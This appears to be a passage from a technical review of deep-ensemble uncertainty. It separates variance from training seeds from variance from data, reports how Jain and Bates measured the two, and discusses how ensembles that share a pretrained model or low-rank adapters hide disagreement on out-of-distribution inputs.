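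$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\bar f_M(x)\big]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[\mu_\infty(x)\big]}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\tfrac1M\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x)\big]}_{\text{seeds}},$$

where $V(x)$ is the variance between seeds for a given training set. Adding members shrinks only the second term.

The two variances can have opposite patterns. In the one-point ReLU example, suppose the label contains a random error of variance 0.1, and a new training set means a new label at the same input. At infinite width, the variances at a test input of norm 1 are:

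| Source | At the training point | At 60° | At 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0 | 0.648 | 1.000 |
| Data | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0 |

An error band based on the ensemble variance would have zero width at the training point, where every member reproduces the full error in the label. For OOD detection, however, seed variance is the better score in this example, because the data variance is lowest at the point opposite the training point, where the label has no influence.

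The same paper removes the seed variance with one extra network, which starts from the same weights as the main one and trains on labels of zero. In the linear account, the extra network's output after training is exactly the part of the initial function that remains in the main network, so subtracting it from the main network's output gives the mean of an infinite ensemble. Retraining on resampled data then yields confidence intervals from as few as four networks.

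Jain and Bates found that seeds outweighed data by very different amounts in different tasks. They measured disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts. The last column gives the data part as a fraction of the seed part:

| Task | Training examples | Starting point | Data ÷ seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Random weights | 0.11 |
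| ImageNet | 1.28 million | Random weights | 0.30 |
| News topics | 120,000 | Pretrained language model | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | Pretrained image model | 0.66 |

The disagreement of a standard ensemble, trained on the original data, closely tracked the seed part, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94 in all four tasks.

These fractions may understate the effect of the data. Jain and Bates only reweighted the existing examples, and no weight was zero. A network that fits every label exactly still does so after this reweighting. In linearised training on squared error, the reweighting doesn't affect the final function. A new dataset would contain different inputs and different label errors.

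Jain and Bates suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting more data. This follows from the formula, because averaging removes seed variance. But extra members add no information about the world, so "epistemic uncertainty" is an odd name for seed variance.

### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

In the two tasks with the highest fractions, all members started from the same pretrained model and so shared most of their initial weights, which may have reduced the seed part. Jain and Bates don't draw this connection. The skin-lesion dataset is also very small, which would make the data part larger.

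The linear account predicts that starting all members from the same pretrained weights removes much of their disagreement. If all their weights are identical, they have the same initial function and kernel, so linearised training takes them to the same final function. Usually, though, each member gets a new output layer with random weights. If this layer is linear and the pretrained features stay fixed, the variance at $x$ is proportional to the squared distance between the features of $x$ and the nearest linear combination of the training examples' features.

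With enough data, this distance is zero for every input. The image model used for skin lesions describes each image by 2,048 numbers, so a linear output layer trained on 900 images leaves at least 1,148 directions in which members can disagree. If the training set contains 2,048 images with linearly independent features, no such direction is left, and all members agree on every image, including photographs unrelated to skin. Jain and Bates instead trained a small two-layer network on these features, which gives members more ways to disagree.

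Low-rank adapters, a popular way to fine-tune large language models, add the product of two small matrices to a weight matrix. Usually one matrix starts at zero and the other at random, so all ensemble members begin as the same function but with different kernels. In the linear account, such an ensemble contains only kernel noise, so the objection of Dern and colleagues applies to it directly.

A shared pretrained model can also hide unfamiliar inputs. If it gives an unfamiliar image almost the same features as a familiar one, every output layer trained on those features produces almost the same output for both. Adding members doesn't help, because they all use the same features. Independently trained networks would fail to flag the image only if most of them happened to give it features similar to those of something familiar.

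Gillis and Trappenberg reach a compatible conclusion in their survey. They distinguish ensembles of complete networks from ensembles whose members share a backbone (all layers except the last few), and find the strongest uncertainty estimates only among ensembles of complete networks. They attribute this to the members reaching substantially different solutions. Fully fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are also complete networks, but they all start from the same solution.

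Fine-tuning could still make copies of one pretrained model diverge, since Jordan's experiments showed that a tiny initial difference can eventually have as large an effect as a new seed. But those networks were trained from random weights for many passes over the data, whereas fine-tuning is usually short and uses a low learning rate. The language models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had different starting weights, so their disagreement is also a poor guide to ensembles fine-tuned from one model. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model and models pretrained from different seeds on the same data, then compare the disagreement within each group on the same OOD inputs.
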